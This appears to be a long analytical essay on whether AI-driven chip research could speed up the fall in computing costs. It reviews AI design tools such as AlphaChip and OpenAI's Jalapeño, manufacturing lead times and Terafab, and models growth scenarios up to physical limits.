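CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and that the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both experts and models expected slower progress than occurred in five of the six. Meng and colleagues suggest that the past was no longer a good guide because policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector.

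This is a small test. It covers six technologies over at most ten years, and the same policies affected several of them, so they aren't six independent cases. The researchers caution against concluding that models are generally better than experts.

*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind power costs also fell far faster than experts had predicted in 2015. By 2020, experts expected future costs to be about half of what they had predicted five years earlier. Trancik and colleagues suggest that experts may dwell on known obstacles, and that people may be bad at imagining the combined effect of many small improvements.

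Experts have also been too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three, according to Farmer and Lafond. So we can't correct for pessimism by assuming that chips will improve faster than experts say.

Experts may be more useful when they rate how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method for turning these ratings into a range of likely learning rates, using technologies with known records. In tests on solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs 83–100% of the time, although wide ranges overlap more easily than narrow ones. The method could help forecast the cost of a new kind of chip that has no production history.

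### What past costs can't rule out

All the standard errors for chips come from periods when people did most of the research, so they measure how much costs varied around the trend under those conditions. If the cost of a transistor fell 145-fold in the next five years, we could be fairly confident that something had changed, because ordinary variation would almost never cause such a large fall.

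The distance of 3.3 standard errors measures how rarely the pace would double if the old process continued, not how likely AI is to double it. Whether AI will change that process depends on how much research it does, how good the research is and how quickly fabs can use the results. Cost data from before AI did this work contain almost no information about these factors.

A long trend can end suddenly. By 2003, processor clock speeds had grown exponentially for decades, and a forecaster could have extrapolated that growth with a narrow margin of error. Growth stopped a year later because of heat, which did not appear in the record of clock speeds. A change in who does the research could likewise break a trend without any warning in the cost data.

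When a break appears, its cause and form may remain unclear. In *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a statistical test suggested that space launch costs had fallen faster with each doubling of experience since 2010, the year Falcon 9 first flew. But a one-time drop in price can make a fitted curve steeper for years afterwards, so the test alone does not establish a lasting change of pace. Chance can also produce an apparent break. Among 50 technologies with unchanged trends, we would expect two or three to fall outside their 95% ranges.

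Conversely, AI could substantially lower hardware costs without causing a detectable break in the trend. If AI research halved the cost of transistors once, the natural logarithm of cost would fall by an extra 0.69, which is less than one standard error for a forecast five years ahead.

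## What has AI changed so far in designing and making chips?

Even a one-time halving of transistor cost can go unnoticed in a cost record, so early effects of AI are easier to find in the individual steps of chipmaking. AI has cut some design steps from weeks to hours. The reported improvements in the chips themselves are much smaller, mostly 3% to 15% for the parts that AI worked on.

### Circuit design

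Language models can rewrite the code that describes a chip's logic and use automated tests to check whether the new circuit still produces the correct outputs.

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the system makes further changes to the best ones. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a matrix multiplication circuit for Google's AI chip, the TPU. Google's engineers confirmed that the smaller circuit worked and planned to include it in a future TPU. However, Google reported that its ordinary design software found the same saving at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

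OpenAI's models made larger changes to Jalapeño. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) describes improvements to the chip's arithmetic circuits and to designs by AMD. Ifeng's *AI Starts to Optimise Its Own "Brain"* (2026) reports that OpenAI began using GPT-4o on the design in early 2025, and that one redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. It also reports that OpenAI estimates the models' changes together shrank the logic in the chip's vector units by about 13% and in its matrix units by about 10%, and that tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

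If these units fill half of the chip, the changes would free about 6% of its area, enough for roughly 6% more computing power. AI chips' performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years over the long term, so this gain equals about two and a half months of progress.

Jalapeño's advantage over competing chips is much larger than 6%, so most of it must come from something else. TechInsights points to the architecture, which keeps data in memory close to the circuits that use it and so uses less energy to move it. SemiAnalysis's *OpenAI Jalapeño: Better Than Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that the chip beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip the firm had been able to test. OpenAI supplied the numbers, though SemiAnalysis watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory.

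OpenAI's models improved important blocks of a leading AMD graphics chip by up to 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area. AMD's engineers had already optimised these blocks heavily. OpenAI says the models made about a year's worth of normal design progress in less than five months. AMD has used some of the changes in a chip it recently sent for manufacture. Gains on AMD's next processor were below 10%.

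If AI could find another 14% every five months, the rate of improvement would rise. If it has mostly found savings that engineers had missed, later gains will be smaller, and the result is a level shift.

### How much design time has AI saved?

Huxiu's *The New Closed Loop of RSI* (2026) puts a normal chip design cycle at 18 to 24 months and reports that AI is bringing it below a year. Roach's *‘This is how AI should be used’* (2026) reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time. The main example is Jalapeño, which took nine months from initial design to tape-out. SemiAnalysis instead counts about 16 months, from when hiring began in mid-2024. A comparison with other chips is fair only if they are all timed from the same stage.

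Much of the wait also comes after tape-out. By SemiAnalysis's dates, tape-out was in late 2025, about a year before OpenAI planned to install the chips. If AI cut design from 18 months to 9 and the remaining steps still took 12, the total time for a chip generation would fall from 30 months to 21, or by 30%. Even instant design would shorten it by only 60%.

### Layout and the AlphaChip dispute

A chip contains dozens of blocks, such as memory systems and computing units, and each block contains large components and many small logic gates. Once the logic is ready, engineers arrange these parts so that the wires are short and signals arrive on time, without overcrowding any area. This step, called floorplanning, took human experts months, while the method that Mirhoseini and colleagues (2021) described in *Nature* took less than six hours. An earlier account, Google Research's *Chip Design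 with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the human time at several weeks.

Google later named the method AlphaChip. It treats a layout as a game:

1. A neural network places one large component at a time on a grid.
2. Other software places the small gates around them.
3. The layout receives a score based on estimates of wire length and crowding.
4. Training adjusts the network to make high-scoring placements more likely.

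Google trains AlphaChip on blocks from earlier TPUs before running it on current ones, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. The network can therefore use what it learned from earlier designs on new ones, which older layout programs could not do.

AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e and 25 blocks of Trillium, a later TPU. The Decoder reports that its layouts had 3.2% shorter wires than human experts' layouts on the v5e and 6.2% shorter wires on Trillium. Shorter wires save power and reduce delays, but shortening them by 6% improves a chip by less than 6%, because much of its power use and delay comes from the logic and memory.

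Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than existing software. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the method with Google's public code and their own reconstruction of the missing parts. A commercial layout program and simulated annealing, a decades-old method based on random changes, usually produced better layouts than the reproduction. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, argued in 2024 that the *Nature* article had left out details needed to check its results, and that commercial software was better and faster.

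*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply by AlphaChip's developers, objects that Cheng and colleagues skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power, and stopped training too soon. It also points to Google's own use of the layouts. The TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after it had started to beat human experts on the usual measures.

The objection about training is strong, since learning from earlier blocks is central to the method. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is also good evidence that its layouts are competitive, because poor ones would damage a multibillion-dollar project. But this use doesn't show how the layouts compare with those from the best commercial alternative. Google mainly compares them with its own engineers' layouts, and outsiders can't run other programs on secret TPU designs. If commercial software would have done just as well,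 AI has had little effect on the finished chips.

AlphaChip has not visibly shortened the time between TPU generations either. Epoch AI's data shows the main generations appearing in 2017, 2018, 2021, 2023 and 2024. Google sent AlphaChip's layouts for the v5e to manufacture in August 2020, but Epoch AI dates the chip's release to August 2023. Google may have used it internally before then.

### Agents that design a whole chip

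In 2026, several teams used AI agents to do most or all of the work of designing a chip from a written specification. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. In 12 hours, and without human help, the agent wrote the logic, tested and corrected it, and produced several versions of a layout ready for manufacture. Nobody has made the chip, but it is predicted to run at 1.48 GHz and to be about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011. These predictions are based on a simulated 7-nanometre manufacturing process, according to devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt*.

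The layout measures 70 by 70 micrometres. Jalapeño is about as large as a single lithography exposure allows, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. That is more than 100,000 times the layout's area. The team behind the layout has since moved on to AI hardware. *CHIA* (2026), a paper on AI-driven hardware research, cites the team's report of an agent that built an inference accelerator in 80 hours.

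The start-up Architect Labs used AI to design Redwood, a larger chip for robots and drones. According to the company, two human architects wrote the specification, and the AI system designed and checked the chip in under two weeks. Redwood so far runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Wallstreetcn's *A Chip Designed Entirely by AI* reports a speed of 250 MHz on the FPGA, and a projected 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano if Samsung makes Redwood on its 8-nanometre process. AI models running on Redwood have also suggested improvements to its design, which is a small but literal hardware feedback loop.

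| Chip | What people did | Design time | Process node | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Conductor's processor | Wrote 219 words | 12 hours | Simulated 7 nm | Layout only |
| Redwood | Two architects wrote the specification | Under 2 weeks | 8 nm in projections | Runs on an FPGA |
| Jalapeño | Engineering teams designed it with AI help | 9 months | 3 nm | Manufactured |

Design time rises steeply from the first row to the last, but so do chip size and the difficulty of fixing a mistake. An error on an FPGA takes hours to fix, while one in a 3-nanometre chip can require new masks and months in a fab.

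Other projects give people a larger role. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested major techniques such as running instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop, while the agents wrote and tested the code. The agents' recorded work included 115 simulations and 40 FPGA implementations but only 4 runs on the physical board. So agents can now do most of the detailed work on small processors, but people often still choose the direction, and the public examples are far simpler than a leading AI chip.

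### Masks, defects and process settings

In manufacturing, much of the measured speedup comes from faster chips running established calculations. Nvidia's cuLitho software, for example, calculates the distorted patterns that masks need. Nvidia announced in March 2024 that TSMC was starting to use cuLitho in production, and that running the calculation on graphics chips instead of ordinary processors made it 40 to 60 times as fast. AI doubled the speed again by producing a nearly correct pattern that conventional physics software then finished. According to Nvidia, a mask that once took two weeks of computing could be ready overnight.

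Two weeks is a small part of the time a chip takes to get from design to data centre. Faster calculation could also improve the chips by making more elaborate mask patterns practical, but Nvidia's speedup figures don't measure any such improvement.

AI can also classify the patterns that faulty chips form on a wafer, which are clues to the cause. A ring near the edge, for example, suggests a different problem from a scratch. Nakazawa and Kulkarni (2018) trained a neural network on simulated wafer maps with 22 kinds of pattern, and it classified about 98% of new simulated maps correctly. This saves engineers time and may help them find a fault sooner. The effect on yield is harder to establish, because engineers still have to find and correct the cause.

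The best controlled test of process tuning came from the equipment maker Lam Research. Kanarik and colleagues (2023) had human engineers and computer algorithms compete to find settings for etching a deep, narrow hole on a simulated machine, where players paid for each test wafer. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Algorithms working alone beat this in fewer than 5% of attempts, because they spent money testing settings that an engineer would have ruled out. When the engineer did the early work and an algorithm finished it, reaching the target typically took about half the cost of the engineer working alone.

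The algorithms in this test started with no information about etching, whereas a 2026 language model has been trained on a great deal of text about it and might need less help. But the test wafers would still cost money and take time. A 50% saving in one of several hundred manufacturing steps is also weak evidence of how much sooner a whole process node would be ready.

### Companies trying to close the loop

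Investors expect much larger effects. Ricursive Intelligence, whose founders led the work on AlphaChip, reached a $4 billion valuation, according to Huxiu. It has trained its own language model to run its chip design platform and released a general-purpose version (*Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*). Huxiu also reports that OpenAI is developing a specialised model with Synopsys, a leading maker of chip design software, and that Discovery Loop, founded by Jeff Dean, plans to work on chip design.

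According to the article, access to data will probably be the main obstacle for these companies. Most good designs belong to chipmakers, which may not want to share them with a potential competitor. OpenAI and Google have an advantage here because they can train and test AI on their own chips.

OpenAI describes the loop as part of its strategy. Its chief financial officer, Friar, writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that AI progress compounds fastest when chips, models and products improve together. Jon Peddie Research reports that two more generations of OpenAI chips are already in development. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it wanted to start doing so, as Axios reports in *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

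Jalapeño closes only part of OpenAI's feedback loop. It runs finished models and isn't meant for training new ones, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and other suppliers for the hardware to train the next models it will use to design chips.

### Has computation started to get cheaper faster?

At first sight, progress in AI chips has sped up. According to Epoch AI, their performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. The long-term trend is 32% a year, which is a doubling every 2.5 years.

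The new figure is a spending-weighted average over all the main AI chips sold each quarter, and it covers just 12 quarters. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the older H100 in most new purchases. A short record that contains one product change can't show whether the underlying pace has risen. Under the earlier assumptions for AI chips, growth of 49% a year over this period would put performance per dollar only about 0.8 standard errors above the old trend.

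Lower precision explains much of the apparent increase. A chip can do more operations per second if it uses shorter, less exact numbers. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones gets the same score for both. But the measure uses each chip's best format. Nvidia's GB300, a later Blackwell chip, scores 50% higher than the earlier GB200 because it does 50% more 4-bit operations per second, even though it does no more 16-bit operations.

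We can remove this effect by recalculating the growth from Epoch AI's sales data, using the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's A100, H100, GB200 and GB300.

| Performance per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term trend since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
| All chips, 2023–2025, fitted trend | 49% | 1.7 years |
| All chips, first quarter of 2023 to last of 2025 | 40% | 2.0 years |
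| The four Nvidia chips, same quarters | 46% | 1.8 years |
| The four Nvidia chips at 16 bits, same quarters | 32% | 2.5 years |

At a fixed precision, the acceleration disappears. The exact match with the long-term trend is partly luck, since a comparison of two quarters depends on which chips were selling in each. But the calculation shows that reasonable choices about what to measure can account for the whole difference between 32% and 49%. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* had earlier found a doubling time of 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning.

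Most of the gain in raw performance came from putting more silicon in each package. The GB200 does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100, but its package joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the H100's single piece. Performance per piece therefore rose by only about 26%. The transistor count rose 2.6-fold, from 80 billion to 208 billion, so performance per transistor hardly changed.

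Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB200 costs about 1.4 times as much as an H100 did in 2025, which makes each piece of silicon about 28% cheaper. Combined with the 26% gain in speed, this gives buyers 1.76 times the performance per dollar. Some of the fall in price may reflect a lower profit margin for Nvidia rather than lower manufacturing costs.

A new process node contributed little to this jump, because TSMC makes both chips on versions of the same 5-nanometre technology. AI design tools could explain part of the 26%, but so could higher power use, minor process improvements and ordinary engineering.

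Specialised circuits have also been a large source of progress, and engineers developed them long before AI could help. Ordinary 32-bit performance rose about 7-fold between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its best Blackwell chip of 2025, according to Epoch AI's hardware data. Peak 16-bit performance rose about 120-fold, mainly because Nvidia added circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices. Such gains may be hard to repeat. Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains from lower precision have been used up, as common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

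Even if the rate has really increased, AI might not be the cause. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If each dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, spending must be growing by about 68% a year. Growth that fast could make costs fall faster by adding production experience and funding more research.

The data also end too early to include most of AI's recent work. Nvidia released the GB200 in 2024, so its designers finished before the agents of 2026 existed. OpenAI's improvements to AMD's designs have only just gone into manufacturing. METR's November 2026 estimate of faster progress at Anthropic can't make up for the missing data, because it covers AI models, not chips.

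Growth in computation per watt shows no clear change of pace either. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency doubles about every two years. The November 2026 overview also gives 40% a year, but its doubling time of 2.7 years implies 29%. It reports that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is a gain of 32% a year. The methods behind these estimates differ too much for a comparison to show whether the pace has changed.

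Peak performance may understate how useful new chips are, because running an AI agent often depends more on memory and on communication between chips than on arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity, the usual measure, grew 2.6-fold. This matters for a hardware feedback loop because the AIs doing the research would be agents. But a single year of data can't show whether this 1.8-fold gap is a one-time gain or a lasting difference in growth rates.

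## How fast could a hardware loop run with AI doing the research?

Even if AI did all the research on chips, masks would still have to be made, and chips manufactured and installed in data centres, before the research made AI any faster. The speed of a hardware loop therefore depends on how long those steps take as well as on how good the research is.

### How long each step takes

IAPS estimates that designing an advanced AI chip takes a year or longer, but OpenAI needed nine months for Jalapeño. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, estimated in 2021 that an advanced process took 14 to 20 weeks to turn a blank wafer into chips, packaging and testing took about 6 weeks, and raising yield and output took about 24 weeks.

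Installation times vary more. According to SemiAnalysis's dates, Jalapeño's planned installation was about a year after its tape-out. If masks, wafers and packaging took seven months of that, about five months remained for fixing problems, building servers and installing them.

A leading-edge fab usually takes three to five years to build (史, 2026, *马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工*). New chipmaking machines can take even longer to develop. ASML is targeting 2033 for a version of its newest lithography machines that uses larger masks (TechSpot, 2026, *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks*).

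| Step | Usual duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 9–24 months | Thinking, calculation and checking |
| Masks | A few weeks | Calculating and writing the patterns |
| Wafer processing | 14–20 weeks | Hundreds of steps, and queues between them |
| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks | Assembly, and tests under stress |
| Raising yield | About 24 weeks | Repeated experiments in the fab |
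| Installation | Several months | Servers, buildings and power |
| New process node | 2–3 years between nodes | New machines, materials and methods |
| New fab | 3–5 years | Construction and equipment deliveries |

Some of these steps overlap. For example, a company can sell its first good chips while engineers are still raising the yield, and engineers start work on a node long before the previous one is finished.

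### Why yearly releases don't mean yearly feedback

Suppose a chip takes 36 months to go from the first ideas to running AI in a data centre, and a company starts a new chip every year. Customers then get a new chip every 12 months. But if a chip arrives at the end of year 3, the first chip it can help develop from start to finish arrives at the end of year 6, because the chips due in years 4 and 5 are already in development.

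Releases come one year apart, but each generation of the feedback loop takes three years. Starting twice as many projects would halve the time between releases without shortening the loop.

The separation isn't complete, because a new chip can help with the later stages of projects already under way. It might speed up the final checks on the year 4 chip, or run the experiments that raise that chip's yield. But by then the engineers have made most of the big design decisions, such as how the chip moves data to and from memory.

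### Taking design time to zero

If design takes 12 of the 36 months and AI cuts that to zero, 24 months remain, and the loop runs 1.5 times as often. If each generation doubles performance, yearly growth rises from 26% to 41%. Speeding up design can't raise growth any further, because no design time is left.

Any further speedup has to come from the physical steps. If AI also halved the 24 months those steps take, the loop would run three times as often as it did at first, and performance would double every year.

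Some physical steps could take much less time. Wafers spend much of their time in a fab waiting for machines, and fabs already speed up urgent batches by letting them skip the queues. Better scheduling or spare machines could shorten the wait for every batch, though spare machines cost money. AI could also predict which experiments are worth running, so that engineers reach a good yield in fewer rounds.

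Other steps have firmer minimum times. Each layer has to be finished before the next one can go on top, and chemical reactions take time to deposit or remove material. If a chip needs 1,000 steps that average an hour each, a wafer takes six weeks even if it never waits. Engineers also need to see how the chips age, so a common reliability test runs them hot for 1,000 hours, another six weeks. They can speed up ageing with more heat, but too much heat causes failures that would never happen in normal use.

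With four more weeks for masks and packaging, these minimums add up to 16 weeks, so the loop could run about ten times as often as one that takes 36 months. That requires a chip that works the first time, an existing process, and a fab with no queues. A company could skip the reliability test and accept more failures, cutting the total to 10 weeks. Redesigned processes with fewer steps could shorten it further, but the total would stay above some minimum, which is enough to rule out a singularity by Ord's theorem.

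### How quickly new chips replace old ones

A new chip raises the average performance of the computers that run AI gradually, as companies add it to the chips they already own. Suppose companies own 100 chips and buy 20 more in a year, each twice as fast as the old ones. Total performance rises by 40%, but the average per chip rises by only 17%. If they keep buying 20 of the new chips a year and retire none, half of their chips are new after five years, and the average is 50% above its original level.

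The lag is much shorter when the stock grows quickly. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so more than 60% of it was less than a year old. If capacity had grown by 20%, only about 17% would have been that new. A slowdown in production would therefore also slow the spread of better designs.

An AI developer can partly avoid the problem by giving its newest chips to the AI that does chip research. This works best while that research needs only a small share of all computing.

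### Terafab as a test

Terafab is the most ambitious current attempt to shorten the physical steps. Musk wants to make masks, fabricate chips and test them in a single building, its research fab in Austin. The goal is to cut the design cycle from 6–9 months to weeks (张, 2026, *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机*).

Putting every step in one building would remove shipping times and many of the delays between companies, but it would not shorten the processing itself. If processing took six weeks and masks and packaging took four, engineers could test about five complete chips a year, one after another. A cycle of a few weeks is more realistic for partial experiments, such as a test of a few layers. These can still be very useful, because they make up much of the work on a new process.

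The second site, in Grimes County, Texas, is for mass production. *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (Graves, 2026) reports that SpaceX had filed permits by early December, as the construction window was opening. Musk has said the long-term cost could exceed $100 billion, compared with $16.8 billion for the first phase, and the two companies have not settled who will pay for what (Prior, 2026, *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla To Weigh Intel As Backup Chipmaker*).

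Musk is aiming for a first test chip from Austin in May or June 2027 and volume production in Texas by the third quarter of 2028, which would be less than two years after construction began, compared with the usual three to five. He called the schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026).

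The project is already running late. ASML was due to deliver an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to Austin by the end of 2026, but Prior reports that it will now come in early 2027 because the test line isn't ready. 东方财富网's *还是选择阿斯麦？* (2026) says SemiAnalysis had expected the main structure of the research fab to take until the end of 2027, which is hard to reconcile with a test chip by June. Tesla has discussed having Intel make its AI chips if Terafab falls further behind.

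Terafab also has a head start because it has licensed Intel's 14A process, which Intel expects to try out in late 2027 and use for mass production in 2028. 史 reports that Terafab's engineers are considering unusual equipment layouts to speed up construction, as well as experimental chips that combine processing and memory. If these methods work, other companies could copy them, and the usual time to build a fab might fall.

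Terafab's long-term plans depend heavily on suppliers. *馬斯克造晶片卡關 關鍵設備傳延到明年* (范, 2026) reports that Terafab may want up to 100 EUV machines between 2027 and 2030, at up to $400 million each. A hundred machines at that price would cost $40 billion, more than twice the investment in the first phase. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, and it has left most of Terafab's possible demand out of its production forecasts because insiders consider the plans too ambitious.

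Terafab's eventual goal is to produce 1 terawatt of computing a year, measured by the power the chips would use. Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?* gives current production as 20 gigawatts a year, or 2% of that. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab* suggests the goal would take more than 150 fabs and trillions of dollars. According to NeuronFeed's *Musk Unveils $20B Terafab Chip Factory in Austin*, Musk argues that without Terafab his companies would be limited to the industry's growth in chip and memory output, about 20% a year. At that rate, the 50-fold increase to 1 terawatt a year would take more than 21 years.

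### Shortages in 2026

A hardware loop would start in an industry that already can't meet demand. According to Asianet Newsable, the International Energy Agency reported in November 2026 that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment were slowing the growth of data centres. *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026) says that ASML's customers are eager to place orders as far ahead as 2030, and that demand for its machines is likely to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028.

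Too few lithography machines limit the number of wafers, too little packaging or memory leaves some processors unusable, and a missing grid connection leaves finished servers without power. If fabs made 44% more processors in a year but memory output grew by 20%, companies could build only 20% more complete systems, unless designers used less memory in each.

Shortages can delay new designs too. 张 reports that Tesla's AI5 chip may miss volume production in 2027, partly because a design partner gave its limited capacity at TSMC to more profitable orders from companies such as Microsoft and Google. Designing the chip faster would not have prevented that delay.

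Higher prices give suppliers a reason to expand, so most of these shortages should ease eventually. But a transformer factory or a power line also takes years to build, and AI can't remove that delay by doing chip research.

### Three cases

The evidence so far allows a rough calculation of how long a tenfold and a thousandfold gain in computation per dollar might take. At the old pace, a doubling every 2.5 years, the logarithmic growth rate is 0.277 a year. The three cases use these assumptions:

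- **Production only.** Production caused half of past progress, and research continues as before. AI and robots raise the growth of chip output from 20% a year to 44%, which doubles its logarithmic rate.
- **Research only.** Research caused all past progress. AI takes over all of it on the first day and initially achieves as much as the people it replaces. Its budget stays the same, so the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to computation per dollar. Better chips join the research immediately.
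- **Both, with delays.** Production and research each caused half of past progress, and output grows by 44% a year. New chips arrive only once every two years, the time left in the earlier example after AI had cut design to zero. The AI researchers always run on the newest chips, and their number also grows with the number of chips.

In the production case, computation per dollar grows at a steady 0.139 + 2 × 0.139 = 0.416 a year. In the research case, the growth rate changes as chips improve:

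growth rate = 0.277 × (performance)^(1 − 1/r)

Here performance means computation per dollar, which starts at 1. In the combined case, each two-year round uses two equations:

new research total = old research total + 2 × (0.277/r) × performance × number of chips

new performance = (new research total)^(r/2) × 2^(years/2.5)

The research total and the number of chips also start at 1. The exponent is r/2 because research caused only half of past progress. The last factor is production's contribution.

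| Case | r | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | | 8.3 | 25 |
| Production only | | 5.5 | 17 |
| Research only, no delay | 1 | 8.3 | 25 |
| Research only, no delay | 3 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Research only, no delay | 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Both, two-year rounds | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Both, two-year rounds | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Both, two-year rounds | 5 | 4 | 8 |

Faster production alone shortens the wait by a third, but progress never accelerates. With research alone, progress is no faster than the old pace if r is 1. If r is 3 or 5, the first tenfold gain takes most of the time, and the next hundredfold gain takes about a year or less. No fab could bring out new generations that quickly.

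With two-year rounds, the combined case at r = 3 reaches 2.2 times its starting performance after two years, 8.9 times after four, 145 times after six and about 36,000 times after eight. Even with the delays, a thousandfold gain takes about a third as long as it would at the old pace.

The delays also make r matter less at first. After four years, performance has risen 6-fold if r is 1, 9-fold if it is 3 and 10-fold if it is 5. The table exaggerates the difference between an r of 3 and an r of 5 because new chips arrive only at the end of a round. If r is 3, performance is up 9-fold in year 4 but can't reach 10-fold until the next chips arrive in year 6.

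The length of a round matters more for the thousandfold gain. At r = 3, that gain takes nine years with three-year rounds and six years with one-year rounds.

### How much room physics leaves

None of these equations includes a physical limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) that chip technology could improve by about 6 orders of magnitude and production on Earth could grow by about 5.

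The first estimate is for computation per joule. It starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, which Davidson and colleagues round up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. That allows 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips manage about 10^13, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of about 3 million.

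Today's type of chip has far less room to improve. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that it could become only about 200 times as efficient, or roughly 2 orders of magnitude.

The limit on computation per dollar is different, because chips can get cheaper without using less energy. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of computation. Even free chips would then make computation only ten times cheaper at current efficiency and electricity prices. If chips became 200 times as energy-efficient, computation could get at most 2,000 times cheaper. To make it 1,000 times cheaper, the chips themselves would also have to become about 1,800 times cheaper for the same amount of computation.

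The combined case with r = 3 goes well past this limit in year 8, so it would need a new kind of hardware by then. With r = 5, the equations give a gain of more than 70 million in year 8, which is more than Landauer's limit allows under the same assumptions, so progress would have to slow before then.

The 5 orders of magnitude for production are based on how much energy could be available. In 2025, AI chips used perhaps 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Davidson and colleagues think this share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase total energy capture by a further factor of 3,000, for a combined factor of 300,000. At 44% growth a year, an increase of that size would take about 35 years.

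The energy supply would become a problem much sooner. In the production-only case, output grows about 430-fold by the time computation per dollar has risen a thousandfold. If each chip still used as much power as it does now, AI would then need most of the electricity the world currently generates. Production at Terafab's goal of 1 terawatt of chips a year would reach this limit even faster. The world uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, so the chips would need all of it after three and a half years. Musk also plans data centres in space, where solar power could in principle provide up to a billion times more energy.

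### Why the loop could run faster

Assuming that AI starts with only as much research capacity as the people it replaces may be far too cautious. Once an AI can do a chip researcher's work, its developer can run as many copies as its computers allow. Epoch AI found 4.6-fold yearly growth in the world's capacity to run agents, a rate that would increase it nearly a hundredfold in three years.

| Starting research effort (r = 3, two-year rounds) | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a thousandfold gain |
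|---|---|---|
| Same as human researchers | 6 | 8 |
| 10 times as much | 4 | 6 |
| 100 times as much | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, the delays set almost the entire timetable, since nothing can happen before the first new chips arrive.

AI research would also improve between chip generations. Better training methods can reach the AIs doing the research within months, and OpenAI's models have already written programs that make existing chips run parts of a model faster. The calculation leaves out both and gives every hardware improvement the same two-year delay, whereas Forethought expects AI developers to prioritize improvements with short delays, such as new designs that existing factories can make.

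The physical limits may also be looser than estimated. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each step, could in principle use less energy than that limit. Nobody has built a practical one for AI, but few people have worked on the problem, and a large research effort carried out by AI might succeed.

### Why it could run slower

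The most optimistic assumption in the calculation is that AI takes over all chip research at once. Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than software research, because much of the hardware knowledge passes from experienced researchers to their apprentices, and few AI developers have access to it. The tasks are also more varied, and researchers often need physical experiments to tell whether an idea works.

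AI can supply only the thinking in research. If thinking makes up 60% of research input and the amount of equipment stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers increases research by only about 52%. At r = 3 with two-year rounds, this limit alone delays the thousandfold gain from year 8 to year 10. If shortages also hold chip output growth at 20% a year, a tenfold gain takes 8 years and a thousandfold gain takes 14. The tenfold gain would then take about as long as at the old pace, but later progress would be much faster.

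If r also fell from 3 to 1 as chips approached the limits of silicon, most of the acceleration would disappear.

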